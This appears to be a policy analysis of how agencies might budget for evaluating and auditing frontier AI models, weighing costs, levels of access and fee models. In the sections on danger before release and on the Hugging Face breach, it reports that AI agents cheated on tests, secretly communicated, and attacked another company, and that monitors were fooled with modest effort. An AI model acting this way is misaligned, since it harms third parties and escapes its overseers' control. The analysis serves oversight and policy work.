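How well this works depends on how often the screen misses a dangerous model. If eight of the 32 models deserve a full evaluation and the screen detects each one 80% of the time, it would miss 1.6 of them on average, and the chance of catching all eight would be only 17%. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance would be 66%. These rates are invented, and no institute has published its own. The agency can catch more of these models by flagging a model on weaker signs of danger. With 13 full evaluations available, it has room for at least five false alarms.

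The screen also has to cover each risk domain separately. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model came first on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An agency that ranked models by overall score could therefore send the wrong one for a full cyber evaluation.

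The United States has adopted a form of triage. Executive Order 14409 directs security agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily offer models above the threshold to the government for up to 30 days. Because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could escape the designation.

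Outsiders can't tell how many models the order will cover. The government finished the testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards. This would take more time and money, but several of those centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

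The EU's AI Office began by sending written questions to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. More than 30 companies received letters, according to 虎嗅网. Reading 30 sets of answers at an assumed two person-weeks each would cost $456,000, about half the price of one full evaluation. The answers can show which companies have done little testing, but they can't reveal a model's ability that the developer itself has missed.

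### Sharing results between institutes

Several organizations often pay for the same test. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who each run overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. This is plausible for agent tests, which are hard to shrink, but not for question sets. Hugging Face supports a shared format, Every Eval Ever, that records the details another team would need to reuse a result.

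Government institutes could save more by dividing the work before they start. Suppose two agencies each have $13 million for evaluations, and each tests a different two of the four risk domains for every model. Each agency's cost per model falls from $948,000 to $474,000. If coordination takes each agency ten person-weeks per model, that cost rises to $550,000, and together they can test 23 models in all four domains. Working separately, they could cover only 13 each, probably with many of the same models on both lists, because both would want to test the most capable ones.

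The joint British and American evaluation of o1 shows that such cooperation is possible, but secrecy has since made American results harder to use. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI no longer published its findings. Institutes can still exchange findings privately, although agreements with developers may restrict what they share. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. Agencies that wanted to share results would have to write that permission into each access agreement.

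Some duplication is worth paying for, because if only one institute tests a model for biological risk, its mistakes affect every country that relies on the result. A second team might find errors sooner, such as the statistical error that inflated some of METR's time horizons. Two agencies could each repeat a tenth of the other's work as a check. At $474,000 for each half of an evaluation, this would add about $47,000 per model to each agency's costs and reduce the number of models they could cover together from 23 to 21.

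## Whether the model is the right unit to budget by

The estimate that half of a $26 million budget could cover 13 evaluations a year measures an agency's work by the number of models it evaluates. Models are easy to count because companies announce their releases, and a legislature can check how many of them the agency tested. Test results can also still affect a release, since the developer can add safeguards or delay it. The agency could also bill developers for each release, so a developer that releases six models in a year would pay for six evaluations.

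Budgeting by model works best if the danger comes mainly when models are released and if every model takes about the same amount of work to test. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Danger before release

Developers often use new models internally to write code and run experiments before customers can use them. METR studied this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report*, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one what confidential information it could disclose, and published its own report in May.

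METR looked for evidence that AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Opportunity depended on each company's monitoring. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

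Testing the models alone could not have supported that conclusion, because the same model is more dangerous in a company that monitors it less closely. METR therefore considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising than assessments of individual models at release, at least for the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The assessment took 13 weeks from the opening of the window to publication on 19 May. METR doesn't say how many people worked on it. Assuming a full-time team of ten, that is 130 person-weeks, which would cost about $1 million at $7,600 each, or $250,000 per company. Preparation before February would add to the total.

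Periodic assessments can also miss what happens between them. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after METR's first assessment window had closed and before the second opened in August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An agency that tested models only at release would never have examined it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had reported in June that this model cheated, and the attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat on a test. Testing a single model had therefore produced a relevant warning, but about the model that ran only a small share of the agents.

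### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes a broader case for treating the company as the unit. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor might approve a well-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. A company can also make a tested model more dangerous by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Combining components that are each safe may create a new risk. A secure public service offers little protection if thieves can copy the model from the company's training systems and run it without safeguards.

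Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, mainly through an API | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems and the company's practices | Months | $1 million or more |
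| AAL-3 (high) | All company activities, with full access to the models | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All company activities and hardware, with checks for deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

They call these costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

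An AAL-1 audit is close to an evaluation of a single model, and its estimated cost falls between the low price for a multi-domain evaluation ($314,000) and the middle price ($948,000). An AAL-2 audit starts at about the middle price but also covers the company's practices. Two AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $2 million per company, about as much as two model evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI each released at least six models in 2026, and evaluating six at the middle price would cost $5.7 million. Company audits would therefore cost less than model evaluations for developers that release many models, but more for those that release only one.

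Part of the saving comes from testing less. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations and add their own attacks, but they don't necessarily run a full set of tests on every new model. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, because repeating everything takes a lot of time and computing power.

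Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor system behavior continuously for changes. An agency that did this would need money for both companies and models. If the $26 million agency gave each of six companies one AAL-2 audit a year at the minimum price, it would spend $6 million of its $13 million evaluation budget. The remaining $7 million would reduce the number of full model evaluations it could buy from 13 to seven, enough for about half of the 15 models expected near the frontier in a year.

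### How access changes the amount of work

The amount of work an evaluation takes depends heavily on what the developer lets the evaluator see, but a fixed price also assumes that the evaluator decides how much work to do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing.

They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied the probe's access to the model, from its answers alone to the calculations in its hidden layers, the stages between input and output. They also varied the number of queries the probe could make and the probe's size, which represented computing power. For each combination, they recorded the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. Combinations with equal scores form a curve that shows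 the rate at which one resource can replace another.

One task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). More queries and a larger probe each reduced the error by up to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more access reduced it by at most 0.03. This makes sense because the answers contain the information the auditor needs.

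Access mattered much more when the probe had to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes replaced a classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With access only to the answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. An auditor with the same access could not detect the manipulation by paying for more queries.

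The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without access to hidden layers, a probe trained on 3,000 replies scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with a thirtieth of the data (100 replies) and 0.98 with all 3,000. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, which suggests that a company could sometimes give an auditor most of the benefit without giving access to the whole model.

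Nobody has shown that the same ratio applies to agent runs. If it did, and each run cost $10, access to one layer would let an evaluator make 100 runs instead of 3,000 and save $29,000. The study simulated audits of small classifiers and open models, and none of the audits tested for a dangerous ability. Compute in the study means the size of the probe, which has little to do with what an evaluator pays for tokens. The lie detectors' average score also fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing.

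The probe's scores also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, it scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. An evaluator who used the same number of queries and level of access for every model would therefore get more reliable results for some than for others, even at the same price.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

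The outside investigation of the July breach shows how access can determine the cost of an investigation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why.

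The investigators agreed to answer only seven questions. These didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although METR could say whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI had also restricted access to the internal model involved, so the investigators could read its transcripts but not test it. More money would not have changed any of these limits.

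The work grew as OpenAI provided more data. The investigators had planned a single two-day visit and started with about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one pass through all of them would take 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The difference matters on a two-day visit because each new question may need another pass.

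Six days of work by three people is 3.6 person-weeks, or about $27,000 at $7,600 a week. METR estimates that the investigation also used tokens worth about $400,000, which OpenAI provided for free. Even if all three had worked full time from their first day on site until publication four weeks later, their labour would have cost only $91,000. In the worked case for one model, by contrast, labour costs almost twice as much as inference.

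The token bill was so high because AI agents did most of the reading. If each transcript contained just 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would need 65,000 hours, or about 35 working years, to read them all. The agents made the investigation possible but also made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

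According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a more complete investigation could take weeks or months to establish the facts, trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check the developer's fixes. An agency that budgets only for releases would have no money set aside for this. Even the short investigation cost between $427,000 and $491,000 including the donated tokens, about half the cost of a full model evaluation.

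### Units that other regulators use

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug fees look like a price per product. For fiscal year 2027, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for a new drug application that requires clinical data and $2,300,376 for one that doesn't. Companies also pay a yearly "program fee" of $416,857 for each approved product covered by the system.

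However, the FDA sets its fees by comparing the resources it needs with the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains, so the application fee is not the cost of reviewing one drug. The base revenue target rose by almost 6% to $1.5 billion for 2027, yet the application fee fell by 1.7%. Application fees have to provide 20% of the revenue and program fees the other 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register. This split gives the FDA a fairly steady income even in years with few applications.

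The fee also leaves out most of the cost of producing the evidence, because drug companies pay for their own clinical trials and the FDA reviews the results. An AI agency that runs its own tests has to pay to produce the evidence as well as judge it. If it relied on developers' tests instead, it could evaluate more models with the same money but would be more likely to miss dangers the developers overlooked.

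The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges by the hour for much of its licensing work, so a complicated application costs more than a simple one. At IFP's rate, a similar charge for AI evaluators would be $190 an hour, so an evaluation that took 36 person-weeks would cost $274,000 in labour and one that took 150 would cost $1.14 million. The agency would not have to guess how difficult a model would be to test, but the developer would pay more if the evaluator was slow or inefficient. Unless the agency billed for tokens separately, the charge would also leave out their cost, which is 36% of the total in the worked case and more than 80% in the Hugging Face investigation.

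The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, measures its inspection effort in days that inspectors spend at a facility. This measure is useful for planning staff and agreeing how much access inspectors will get, but it leaves out work done elsewhere, such as analysing samples and satellite images. By this measure, the Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 inspection days, which doesn't include the $400,000 of tokens. Member states fund the agency mainly through general contributions, so inspectors don't depend on a fee from the facility they visit.

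### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

The United States is now moving towards audits of companies, commissioned by the companies themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

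*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in formal qualifications, but the gap also affects the budget. Six audits would cost $1.8 million in total at the lowest AAL-1 price and at least $6 million at AAL-2, and either set might satisfy the commitment to hire an auditor.

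When companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn audits into rubber stamps and suggest that the money could come instead from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They don't recommend a particular system because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

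The choice of unit affects this pressure. If the auditor charges per model, a developer that releases models often becomes a valuable repeat customer. An auditor paid by the hour may also want to keep the client happy, and has less reason to finish quickly. If a single contract covers the whole company, the auditor could lose all of that client's work after one critical report. Changing the unit therefore does little to make the auditor more independent if the company can still replace it.

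Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't fully solve the problem either. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies withdraw without public notice and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It acknowledges that needing good relationships with companies affected such decisions. During the Hugging Face investigation, its researchers were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more directly than a different source of funding.

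Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, face a stronger version of the same problem because they rely on the company for daily cooperation, though they can see more than an evaluator with only API access. Two evaluators at each of the six companies would cost $4.2 million a year at IFP's $350,000 per employee, as much as four or five full model evaluations. If a public agency paid them and moved them between companies, they would depend less on any one developer. The agency would still need other staff to test new models, since two people could not complete 80 person-weeks of work before a typical release.

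An agency could combine the units by charging companies a yearly levy and a fee for each release, as the FDA does. Suppose the $26 million agency expects 13 models from six companies. If it followed the FDA's split and raised 20% of its budget from release fees and 80% from levies, it would charge $400,000 per release and about $3.5 million a year per company. If 20 models arrived, the seven extra would bring in $2.8 million in fees but cost $6.6 million to test. If the agency instead raised its whole budget from release fees of $2 million, a year with only eight models would cut its income by $10 million and its testing costs by just $4.7 million.

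A release fee equal to the marginal cost, $948,000 in the worked case, would avoid both problems. It would pay for each additional evaluation, and a levy averaging about $2.3 million per company would cover the remaining $13.7 million. Under an equal levy, Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, would pay as much as OpenAI, so the agency might base the levy on spending on frontier models instead. The agency would also have to make sure the release fee didn't encourage developers to keep dangerous models internal or describe new models as minor updates. The levy could pay for company audits and incident investigations, which would let the agency examine those models without waiting for a release.
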